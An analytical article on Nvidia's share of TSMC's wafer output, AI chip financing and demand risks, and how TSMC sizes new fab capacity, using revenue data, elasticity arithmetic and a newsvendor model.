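These results depend on assumptions that Epoch AI cannot check, such as die yields. In its methodology, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) account for about 10 percent of advanced wafers in 2025, while in its shorter analysis they account for 12 percent. The shorter analysis assumes that wafers leave the fab 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, instead of 10, so it compares the same year's chips with an earlier and smaller supply of wafers.

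Nvidia's share of the 3-nanometre node is now rising quickly because Rubin uses it. SemiAnalysis expected AI chips to take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures include Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips, so Nvidia's share is probably well below them. Some of Nvidia's new 3-nanometre orders also replace its 5-nanometre orders. When a customer orders Rubin GPUs instead of Blackwell GPUs, TSMC makes more 3-nanometre wafers, but its total wafer count may hardly change.

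### Nineteen percent of the revenue

TSMC's annual report lists every customer that accounts for at least a tenth of its revenue but does not name them. In 2025 Customer A paid NT$727 billion, or 19 percent of the total, up from 12 percent in 2024. Customer B paid NT$645 billion, or 17 percent, down from 22 percent.

Customer A is very probably Nvidia. Its payments rose by 106 percent in a year, and Epoch AI's estimate of the wafers in Nvidia's AI chips rose by 110 percent. No other customer seems likely to have doubled its orders from such a high level. Customer B's payments grew by only 3 percent, which would fit Apple, and the technology site Wccftech put Apple's share of TSMC's 2024 revenue at 24 percent, close to Customer B's 22 percent.

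If so, Nvidia paid TSMC about $23.4 billion in 2025. A 19 percent share of TSMC's revenue does not mean a 19 percent share of its wafers, for two reasons.

The first is packaging, for which Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, 58.5 percent of the supply. These wafers carry the wiring between dies, and TSMC does not count them in its shipments of finished silicon. At Epoch AI's figure of $17,000 each, they cost Nvidia about $6.4 billion. Without packaging, Nvidia's payments to TSMC fall to $17 billion, about 15 percent of TSMC's revenue excluding packaging.

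Price makes a larger difference. A 5-nanometre wafer sells for about $17,500, while TSMC's average wafer, including older nodes, brings in about $7,300 excluding packaging. So $17 billion buys roughly 970,000 wafers at the 5-nanometre price, or 6.5 percent of TSMC's shipments. Nvidia's total could be higher only if it bought many wafers on older nodes or paid less per wafer than Epoch AI thinks.

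The 970,000 wafers far exceed the 283,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia's AI GPUs. Part of the difference must come from Nvidia's gaming GPUs, general-purpose processors and network chips, which TSMC also makes but Epoch AI doesn't count. Nvidia may also pay more per wafer than the estimates assume, and some of the money may be for other services. Or Epoch AI's count of AI wafers may be too low, as SemiAnalysis's much higher ratio for Rubin would suggest. Public figures don't show how much each of these contributes, so the estimate for 2025 can't be much more precise than 2 to 6.5 percent.

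Even the top of that range makes it much harder to believe that Nvidia alone will double TSMC's capacity. If other customers' orders stayed flat, Nvidia's orders would have to grow 16-fold to double the total if it now uses 6.5 percent of the wafers, and 51-fold if it uses 2 percent. Over ten years, that means growing 32 or 48 percent a year. Nvidia's share has probably risen in 2026, which would lower the required growth rates somewhat.

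### Getting more computing from a wafer

The number of wafers Nvidia needs to supply a given amount of computing power changes with every generation of chips. Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on a similar area of silicon, mostly because it uses a denser node. Yet Nvidia rates it at 5 times Blackwell's speed for running AI models and 3.5 times for training them. Denser circuitry explains only part of that gain, and the rest comes from how Nvidia uses the transistors.

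One way to use them better is to calculate with less precise numbers. AI models consist largely of multiplications, and a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a die. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move between chips faster. On Nvidia's GPUs, halving the number of bits has typically doubled the peak speed. The H100 introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Blackwell introduced 4-bit. This source of improvement may be running out, because models lose accuracy when the numbers get much shorter than four bits.

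Designers can also devote more of the die to the operations that AI models use most, or arrange the memory so that the circuits spend less time waiting for data. The real gain from a new generation is often smaller than the advertised one, because peak ratings ignore the time lost when memory can't keep up.

TSMC has been making CoWoS packages 3.5 times the reticle limit since 2024, expects to finish qualifying a 5.5-times version in 2026, and is developing a 9.5-times version. A larger package holds more dies and memory, so each "GPU" uses more wafers. But dies exchange data faster within a package than between packages, which can increase how much useful work each die does. Anyone forecasting wafer demand from the number of GPUs has to know which package Nvidia is shipping, as the two possible versions of the Rubin Ultra rack show.

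AI agents, by contrast, increase the need for wafers. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs and searching files, and much of that work runs on general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. SemiAnalysis expects the number of these processors per GPU to rise gradually, partly because agents need coordination and partly because of training methods that have models practise tasks. If Nvidia went from one Vera for every two GPUs to one for each, a million GPUs would need another 11,000 wafers, on the same guess about Vera's size, or a quarter of the number needed for the GPU dies.

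On balance, each wafer now delivers far more computing than it did a generation ago, which makes the growth in Nvidia's wafer orders more striking. If a new generation provides five times as much computing per wafer and Nvidia still doubles its wafer orders, its customers must be buying ten times as much computing. Lower costs may be one reason they buy so much more. If demand for computing only tripled, Nvidia would need fewer wafers than before.

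### Nvidia's demand since January

Huang has made several statements about growth since the dinner in Taipei, and most of them do not measure wafers.

On 5 June, Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had raised its capacity "by 2x for the second half" of the year (Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026)). Nvidia has no fabs, so he must have meant capacity at its suppliers. He had just described shortages across the whole supply chain, and he did not say whether he meant wafers, packaging, memory or finished racks. He also didn't say what period he was comparing with. Nvidia's revenue from August to October turned out to be 103 percent higher than a year earlier but only 20 percent higher than in the previous quarter, so he was probably comparing the second half of 2026 with the second half of 2025.

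In August Nvidia gave investors its first revenue forecast for a full year ahead (Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026)). It expected revenue to grow 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the end of that fiscal year (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026)).

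Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Scotland, Huang told reporters that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. Of his statements, this comes closest to a count of wafers. If the product mix and yields stayed the same, twice as many chips would need twice as many wafers. They won't stay quite the same, since Rubin Ultra may have more dies than Rubin.

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*, pointed out that Huang's expectation is also hard to reconcile with the forecast of 70 percent revenue growth. If Nvidia sold twice as many chips for 70 percent more revenue, it would earn 15 percent less per chip. But prices have been rising. Customers have been told to expect increases of more than 15 percent on some AI servers because memory costs more, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. The most likely explanation is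 that Huang was describing what Nvidia could sell. Kress had said in August that revenue could double if supply allowed. Huang may also have meant a different twelve months, or have been counting smaller chips along with GPUs.

On 1 December Kress put the growth forecast at about 75 percent, from a higher starting point, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If Nvidia's average price per chip rose by 15 percent, that revenue growth would mean 52 percent more chips. This estimate is a better guide to next year's wafer count than Huang's doubling because Kress's forecast accounts for what suppliers can deliver.

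Nvidia's quarterly revenue is a poorer guide to how many wafers it needs. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. I/O Fund puts the price of a Rubin rack at $7.8 million. If all the data-centre revenue had come from these racks, Nvidia would have sold about 13,800 of them, and their GPU dies would have needed only 44,000 wafers. But Vera Rubin had only begun to ship, and Nvidia was mostly selling cheaper Blackwell systems, so the same revenue took more chips and more wafers. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, revenue could rise substantially without any increase in wafers.

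In 2025, by contrast, the wafers in Nvidia's AI chips more than doubled by Epoch AI's estimate, while its revenue grew by about 65 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Customers were moving from Hopper, the generation of the H100, to Blackwell, which has two large dies instead of one. Nvidia also used wafers for chips that brought in no revenue that year. US export restrictions left it with between 600,000 and 700,000 unsold H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, and it had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of the year. At the yield in the worked example, those chips used around 30,000 wafers, roughly a tenth of the year's total.

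Nvidia also reported $390 billion in supply commitments as of 25 October. These are closer to a promise to suppliers than a sales forecast is, but EconoTimes does not break them down by supplier, and most of the money is unlikely to be for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 logic wafers made up only 13 percent of the four big designers' spending on AI chip components, while memory made up 60 percent. Memory has become more expensive since then.

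None of these statements supports the claim that Nvidia alone will double TSMC's capacity, but the more modest part of Huang's forecast, that Nvidia's own demand would more than double, looks likely to come true early. At 52 percent growth a year, the number of chips doubles in 20 months. Even if that rate is somewhat off, Nvidia could be ordering twice as many wafers before the end of 2027 as it did in early 2026, about eight years before the date Huang gave for TSMC.

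## Whether demand for AI chips will last

Nvidia's orders could double well before Huang's ten years are up, but the companies that buy its chips are spending ahead of their income. The money must eventually come from people and businesses that pay for AI services, and it reaches TSMC only through several other companies. Lenders and investors have paid part of the cost so far because they expect users to pay much more later.

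### Who pays for the chips

Individuals pay for chatbots and coding tools by subscription. Businesses often pay by the amount of text or code a model processes, using their budgets for software and staff. Many people pay nothing, so advertisers cover some of the cost of serving them, and AI companies cover the rest in the hope that these users will pay one day.

Much of this money goes to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The developers pay with revenue from customers and money from investors. Anthropic raised more from investors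 on 19 November in the largest stock-market flotation ever, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*.

The cloud companies buy Nvidia's systems to rent out, but they also use many for their own products, such as search and advertising. Four of the biggest US technology companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and the chips inside them, according to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026). A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60 percent of its total cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

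Until recently, the cloud companies met most of this cost themselves, as the Bank of England's *All chips in!* noted, but they now borrow much more. In its December *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank expected about half of the next five years' spending on AI infrastructure to come from outside finance, mostly debt. The cloud companies' AI-related bond sales were on course to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about two-fifths of the four companies' planned spending. The true share is probably lower, since the Bank's group of cloud companies also includes Oracle and SpaceX, but the figure leaves out borrowing other than bonds.

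Some suppliers, including Nvidia, also put money into their customers. The best-known case is Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, which reporters asked Huang about in Taipei. TSMC does not put money into its customers. When an analyst asked in July whether it might finance its customers' customers, Wei answered "So far, no", according to LSEG's transcript. TSMC would therefore not lose any loans if an AI developer failed, but it could still be left with idle fabs.

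### The case for ten years of growth

Huang attributes the growth in Nvidia's sales to AI spreading from one industry to the next. Wei goes further and calls AI a new industry that will change cars, robots and eventually every other business. On the July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked him whether TSMC would still be short of capacity at the end of 2027. Wei forecast very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but cautioned that it could dip.

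Wei hears directly from Nvidia and the cloud companies, and he has some reason to be careful, because TSMC pays for fabs that stand idle. But he was also defending a large spending increase to investors, and much of his information comes from customers who want him to build more. His outlook covers less than half of the decade in Huang's forecast.

Users are already paying large sums for AI. By May, OpenAI and Anthropic each had annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimated that month that OpenAI earned about $6.5 million in revenue per employee and Anthropic about $14 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of large public companies. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

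Demand for AI chips may depend more on agents than on the number of users. A chatbot can answer a question with one call to the model, while an agent may make dozens of calls for a single task. In October, Wei cited the shift from chatbots to agents as a reason for rising chip demand, according to the Wallstreetcn transcript. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of installed chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Despite this growth in capacity, companies that rent out chips said in November that customers were lined up for years (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

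Stewart also cites an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, and customers would still have to be willing to pay for that many.

Governments are the newest buyers and are small ones for now. Constantin reported in September that the European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", large public-private data centres with about 100,000 chips each. If all 700,000 chips were two-die GPUs like Rubin, their dies would take about 31,000 wafers at the yield assumed earlier, or 0.2 percent of what TSMC shipped in 2025. The budget is about €30 billion, but governments had firmly committed only about €1 billion of the public share, roughly a day's revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business.

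Governments can also hold demand back, because a cloud company that can't get permission to build data centres has no use for more chips, even if it has customers waiting. Mollman (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that American voters backed some kind of restriction or ban on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium.

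### Debt and circular financing

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one company could spread to others because so many now owe each other money.

The Bank of England puts the cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. This is not an estimate of losses. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as ordinary debt. Some of these commitments arise when a cloud company has someone else build a data centre. A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows the money and owns the building, and the cloud company signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the loan. This keeps the debt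 off the cloud company's books, but the company still has to pay the rent if AI revenue disappoints.

Financing is circular when a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money renting computing from a cloud company, which then buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems. Nvidia has made real sales and owns part of the developer, but no user has paid anything yet. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses its investment and a customer.

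In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel similarly lent money to the phone companies that bought their equipment. When those companies ran out of cash in 2001, they stopped repaying the loans and ordering equipment. Internet use kept growing, but the networks had enough spare capacity to carry the extra traffic. TSMC, which made chips for many kinds of electronics, saw its revenue fall by about a quarter in 2001.

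There are good arguments against this comparison. Unlike most of the new phone companies, the largest buyers of AI chips are among the most profitable companies in the world, and their data centres are full. Nvidia's investments are also too small to explain most of its sales. Huang's upper limit for the whole investment in OpenAI is $100 billion. Even if Nvidia invested all of that in a single year and got every dollar back in orders, those orders would be less than a quarter of its annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The Bank itself also found that the financial system had coped well so far.

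Ordinary borrowing is the larger risk. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, while interest rates are rising. If lenders began to expect less revenue from AI, they would charge more or lend less, and the weaker cloud companies would have to cut their chip orders even if their customers wanted more computing.

Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November, although the company raised its revenue forecast in the last week of that period. Bomey attributes the fall to tighter credit and doubts about AI spending, as well as the scandal around Huang. Chinese technology shares had fallen earlier, with one index down about 40 percent from its midyear peak by late October.

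American AI shares then recovered part of their losses. *AI强势反弹难掩泡沫与美联储双重风险* (2026), published on 1 December by the Chinese financial site CFi, still listed the same open questions, such as whether the industry had built too much and how long investors would tolerate the debts of companies like Oracle. Share prices alone are weak evidence about chip orders, but they affect how cheaply AI developers can raise money for computing.

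### How much revenue the spending needs

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, became one of the best-known sceptics in 2024 by calculating that AI companies would have to earn $600 billion a year to justify the chips they were buying. They were earning far less at the time. Epoch AI's cost figures allow a similar calculation for 2026.

At $38 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts of data centres. Spread over five years, the building cost comes to $146 billion a year, and running them adds $17 billion. One year's spending therefore needs about $163 billion of revenue in each of the next five years just to break even, before interest or profit. If the companies spent the same amount every year, the bill would reach about $815 billion a year by the fifth. (This is somewhat too high, because buildings last longer than five years and not all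 of the money goes to AI.)

Anthropic alone spends about a quarter of $163 billion a year on computing, and that spending has been quadrupling each year. If that trend continues, a few developers could soon cover the cost of the 2026 data centres. But developers can keep paying only if their customers keep paying them, and those customers need to get something worth more than the price.

The evidence is weakest on this point. In July the Bank of England cited "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" and questioned whether companies could make money from AI, as quoted in Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The usual reply is that firms took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and that profits followed. This is a reasonable argument about AI, but a company with bonds to repay in five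 years would need the profits sooner.

### When chips last longer

Cloud companies buy chips to add computing capacity and to replace old equipment. Orders therefore depend on how fast AI use is growing as well as on its current level.

Suppose the cloud companies have 100 units of computing and retire a fifth of it each year. If they want 50 percent more next year, they have to buy 50 units to grow and 20 to replace what they retire, or 70 in all. They now have 150 units. If they want only 20 percent more the year after, they need 30 to grow and 30 as replacements, or 60 in all. Purchases have dropped by 14 percent while AI use is still growing by 20 percent. If the companies also start retiring only a tenth of their chips each year, they buy 45 units, and purchases are down 36 percent.

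Slower growth in AI use could therefore be enough to cause a dip of the kind Wei mentioned. Such a dip would hurt TSMC but would not necessarily make Huang's forecast wrong. If Nvidia's orders grew by 50 percent a year for three years and then fell by 36 percent, they would still be more than twice as large as at the start.

How long AI chips last is disputed. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the cloud companies of making their profits look better by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He argued that a chip loses its value after two or three years because new ones come out so often. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers write off GPUs over four to six years, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use.

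If Nvidia is right that customers can keep their chips for six years, that is good for the cloud companies' lenders but less good for Nvidia, because customers will replace fewer chips each year. If Burry is right, the cloud companies earn less than they report but will have to buy new chips sooner, if they can still afford them. The current shortage probably makes chips look longer-lived than they are, because customers who can't get new ones will pay to rent old ones.

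### Cheaper AI and total spending

AI is also rapidly getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents per question for an OpenAI model to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

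Only a small part of the fall in AI's price comes from better chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. If this compares exponential rates, which seems likely, computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of eight or nine must come mainly from better models and software, which let the same chips do more work. If people kept giving AI the same tasks, those tasks would need almost 90 percent less computing after a year.

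Whether total spending on AI falls when the price drops depends on how much more AI people use. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. In the simplest model, use is proportional to *P*^(−*e*), where *P* is the price. Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to *P*^(1−*e*). A lower price raises spending if *e* is greater than 1 and reduces it if *e* is less than 1.

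| Elasticity | Growth in use after a 13-fold price fall | Total spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | 0.28 times |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | 3.6 times |

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for many more things. Benjamin Dichter makes the same argument for AI in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. He argues that much useful work needs only a good-enough model applied thousands of times, and becomes worth doing once the model is cheap.

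Wei said in October that free, open models would raise chip demand for a similar reason, by making AI cheaper to adopt. But such models could also take revenue from the developers that pay for most of the computing. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this threat is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers' own models are getting cheaper just as quickly (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

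Measurements of elasticity are mixed. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It found demand inelastic overall, since businesses with important tasks kept paying high prices. But some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that total use rose. The study mostly compares models of different quality, so it provides little evidence about what happens when all of them get cheaper at once.

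Elasticity may also fall as AI matures. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that independent developers are very sensitive to price, chatbot users less so, and businesses that have built AI into their products even less. Demand from robots and medical systems that need AI around the clock is the least sensitive. As the less sensitive groups grow, each price cut will add less new use than the last. For example, a hospital that already checks every scan with AI won't take more scans if the software's price halves.

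So far, spending has risen as prices have fallen. Nvidia's shares lost 17 percent in a day in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek scared investors by releasing a capable and very cheap model, but Nvidia's revenue grew by about 65 percent over the following fiscal year. If Anthropic's spending on computing rises fourfold while the price of a given result falls 13-fold, it could produce 52 times as much of the same work, an elasticity of about 1.5.

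That number is too good to take literally. Part of the spending goes on training new models, and investors pay for some of it. Customers also tend to move to better, more expensive models instead of paying less for last year's performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out that Roodman's figure does not measure the average price customers pay. That average has probably fallen much less than 13-fold.

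Efficiency alone is therefore a weak reason to expect fewer chip orders in the next few years. It would become a stronger reason if the best models stopped improving, because customers would have little reason to switch to newer ones, while software would keep reducing the computing each task needs.

### Early signs of a fall

If demand weakened, the hourly price of renting a GPU would probably drop first. A cloud company with idle chips can cut its price in a day, while a data centre under construction is hard to cancel. Rental prices for older chips would be the most informative, since customers would give those chips up first once newer ones were easy to get.

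A slowdown in AI developers' spending on computing would be more serious. If Anthropic's spending went from growing fourfold a year to growing 50% a year, cloud companies would soon notice, and by the arithmetic above they might order fewer chips even though Anthropic was still expanding. Rising spending would also be a bad sign if the developers' revenue stopped keeping up with it, because investors would be paying for a larger share of the growth.

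The cloud companies update their spending plans every quarter. By November, analysts had begun to trim their forecasts of that spending, according to Thoelcke, but a cut by one of the companies would be a much stronger sign that demand was weakening. Interest rates on the most indebted companies' bonds might rise faster than those on other corporate bonds before any such cut.

Unused chips are harder to interpret. Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses because data centres don't yet have the electricity to run it. Its owners may pause their orders until the power arrives, which would look from the outside much like a loss of interest in AI. Rental prices could show which is happening, since they would stay high if a lack of power were the only problem.

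If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC would be affected later than Nvidia. Nvidia's supply commitments might require it to keep accepting wafers for some time after its customers became hesitant to buy, and the unsold chips would first appear in Nvidia's inventory.

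## How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC has to start building a fab before it has firm orders. Construction takes two to three years, so Wei expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add supply mainly in 2028 and 2029. The company must estimate what Nvidia and its other customers will want by then, and it bears most of the cost if the estimate is too high.

### Customers' forecasts and TSMC's checks

The estimate starts with customers' plans. Designing a chip for a new node takes two or three years, and production takes another year or two to reach full volume. A company that wants to sell a new chip in 2029 is already working on it with TSMC's engineers, who learn which node it will use and roughly how many wafers it expects to need. In January, Wei said that customers now came to TSMC at least two to three years ahead, according to LSEG's transcript. By July, he was saying that it took more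 than five years to get from the start of a new technology to high-volume production.

TSMC adds these forecasts together to get a bottom-up figure for demand, and compares it with a top-down estimate of the whole market. It hasn't published either calculation. For AI, a top-down estimate could start from what the cloud companies can afford, or from how much electricity their data centres will have, and calculate the number of wafers from that. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many tokens and gigawatts lay behind TSMC's AI forecast. Wei replied that he had lost track of the tokens and that wafers were still scarcer than power.

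Wei also talks to the cloud companies, some of which now ask TSMC for capacity directly. On the January call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan raised the fear of an AI bubble, and Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." He said carelessly spending $52 billion to $56 billion would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months asking customers and all the big cloud companies whether the demand was real. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich".

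He also asked about electricity. One cloud company told him it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that he should worry about silicon instead. TSMC still looked into the supply of turbines, cooling systems and racks.

By July TSMC was checking data centres' buildings, locations and racks to make sure its chips would not end up in storage, Wei told analysts (LSEG). In October he said that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American sites, and that the cloud companies were well prepared (Wallstreetcn transcript).

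These inspections are better evidence than the interviews, because a cloud company that wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate its needs, but a half-finished building is hard to fake. But the inspections cover only the near future. A data centre under construction in late 2026 will mostly take chips from fabs that already exist, while TSMC is deciding on fabs for 2029. That far ahead, it has only its customers' plans. A cloud company's wealth also doesn't show that its own users will keep paying for AI.

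Finally, TSMC judges how far to believe what it has been told. Wei said in July that he thought every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

### Why honest forecasts add up to too much

Wei attributed this to ambition rather than dishonesty, saying that his customers are all aggressive because that is a chief executive's job. Suppose the world will buy 10 million AI accelerators in some future year. Nvidia plans on 8 million, Google on 2.5 million, AMD on 1.5 million and Amazon on 1 million. Each company might win that much business, but the plans add up to 13 million, so a foundry that believed all four would build 30 percent too much.

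Shortages make the problem worse because they reward customers for ordering more than they need. If a customer needs 60,000 wafers and expects TSMC to deliver only two-thirds of any order, it will order 90,000. When others do the same, orders rise 50 percent above real need, the shortage looks more severe, and customers have a reason to inflate their next orders too. Once new fabs open and TSMC can deliver in full, the customer cancels the extra 30,000 wafers.

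The last general chip shortage ended much like this. During the pandemic people bought more computers and game consoles, carmakers rushed to replace chip orders they had cancelled, and by 2021 many buyers were stocking up. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, suspected hoarding because more chips were going into factories than were coming out in finished products. That year TSMC announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years. In 2022 sales of computers and phones fell, and buyers cut their orders while they used up their inventory. Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion in one quarter, mostly for excess inventory. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9 percent in 2023.

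TSMC responded by cutting capital expenditure from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023, judging by its published totals, and it spent slightly less again in 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so TSMC was spending less just as demand for AI chips surged, which partly explains today's shortage.

Hoarding is probably easier to detect this time. In 2021, chips costing a few dollars passed through distributors to thousands of manufacturers, whereas most AI accelerators go to a small number of cloud companies, in racks that cost millions of dollars and need a building with a lot of power. But TSMC's customers now depend more on the same few buyers. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 58 percent in 2025. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on data-centre spending,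 so a fall in that spending would reduce all their orders at once, and having many customers would protect TSMC less.

### The newsvendor rule

Even a company with an unbiased forecast doesn't know exactly what demand will be, so it has to decide whether it would rather risk building too much or too little. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but the seller loses sales if the papers run out.

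Let *Cu* be the cost of having one unit too few and *Co* the cost of having one too many. If *p* is the probability that existing capacity will meet demand, one more unit brings in *Cu* with probability 1 − *p* and wastes *Co* with probability *p*. It is worth adding as long as (1 − *p*)*Cu* is greater than *pCo*. The company should therefore keep building until

*p* = *Cu*/(*Cu* + *Co*).

If a missed sale costs TSMC as much as an idle machine, it should build enough to have an even chance of meeting all demand. If a missed sale costs more, it should build more.

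Suppose TSMC sells a wafer for $20,000, about what Epoch AI estimates for the 3-nanometre node, and earns a gross margin of 60 percent. The wafer then costs $8,000 to make. Assume $5,000 of this goes on machines, buildings and staff, which TSMC must pay for even when the line is idle, and $3,000 on materials and power. TSMC loses $12,000 in profit for each wafer it lacks the capacity to make, and $5,000 for each wafer of capacity it doesn't use. Under the rule, it should build enough capacity to have a 12/17, or 71 percent, chance of meeting all demand. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month, TSMC should build capacity for 171,000.

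This seems too generous for a company that investors know for its caution, and the simple version leaves out some of TSMC's reasons to build less. A customer that can't get a wafer this year may have no other supplier and will order it next year instead. If half of the unmet orders come back, a missing wafer costs TSMC only $6,000. An idle line may also stay idle for more than a year, as happened after 2022.

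| Who decides, and on what assumption | Cost of one wafer too few | Cost of one too many | Target chance of meeting demand | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, if it loses every unmet order | $12,000 | $5,000 | 71% | 171,000 |
| TSMC, if half of unmet orders return | $6,000 | $5,000 | 55% | 155,000 |
| TSMC, if idle lines also stay idle for two years | $6,000 | $10,000 | 38% | 138,000 |
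| Nvidia, if TSMC pays for idle lines | $660,000 | $0 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Nvidia, if it pays for idle lines itself | $660,000 | $5,000 | 99% | 199,000 |

Nvidia's figures are so different because it sells the same silicon for far more. At the 70 percent yield assumed earlier, a wafer produces about 22 two-die GPUs. If Nvidia earned $30,000 on each, one missing wafer would cost it $660,000. The $30,000 is a cautious guess, since a GPU and its share of a rack sell for over $100,000. Idle machines cost Nvidia nothing if TSMC owns them, so by this rule Nvidia should want enough capacity to cover every possible level of demand.

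The last row shows that Nvidia would want almost as much capacity even if it had to pay for the idle machines itself, because $5,000 is trivial next to the profit on 22 GPUs. Nvidia wants more fabs than TSMC does because an extra wafer is worth much more to Nvidia than to TSMC, as well as because Nvidia has an interest in a higher forecast.

The gap is smaller in practice, because a wafer earns Nvidia nothing without memory, packaging and a data centre with enough power, and because GPU prices would fall if supply became plentiful. The $5,000 also leaves out the return that TSMC's shareholders expect on the money invested in a fab. All the dollar amounts are illustrative, but the gap between the two companies is so large that better numbers would be unlikely to close it.

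### Prepayments and purchase commitments

Since Nvidia has more to lose from a shortage, it can afford to pay TSMC to take the risk. One way is to prepay for wafers while TSMC is still building. TSMC deducts the prepayment from the price of later wafers, and Nvidia loses some or all of it if it doesn't order them.

If Nvidia forfeited a $3,000 deposit for each reserved wafer it didn't take, an idle line would cost TSMC only $2,000 per wafer. Assuming half of unmet orders return, TSMC's target would rise from 55 to 75 percent and its capacity from 155,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. If all the wafers were for Nvidia, Nvidia would lose an average of about $84 million a month in deposits, but the added capacity would let it sell the GPUs from about 7,000 more wafers in an average month and earn an extra $4.6 billion in profit.

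Nvidia has made such payments before. In 2021, during the last shortage, it disclosed more than $1.5 billion of advance payments under long-term supply agreements. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has published the current terms between them.

In a purchase commitment, by contrast, the buyer promises to take goods later and may pay nothing upfront. Nvidia's supply commitments of $390 billion in October were more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Such promises still move risk away from suppliers. When the US government restricted sales of H20 chips to China in 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it couldn't sell and materials it had agreed to buy.

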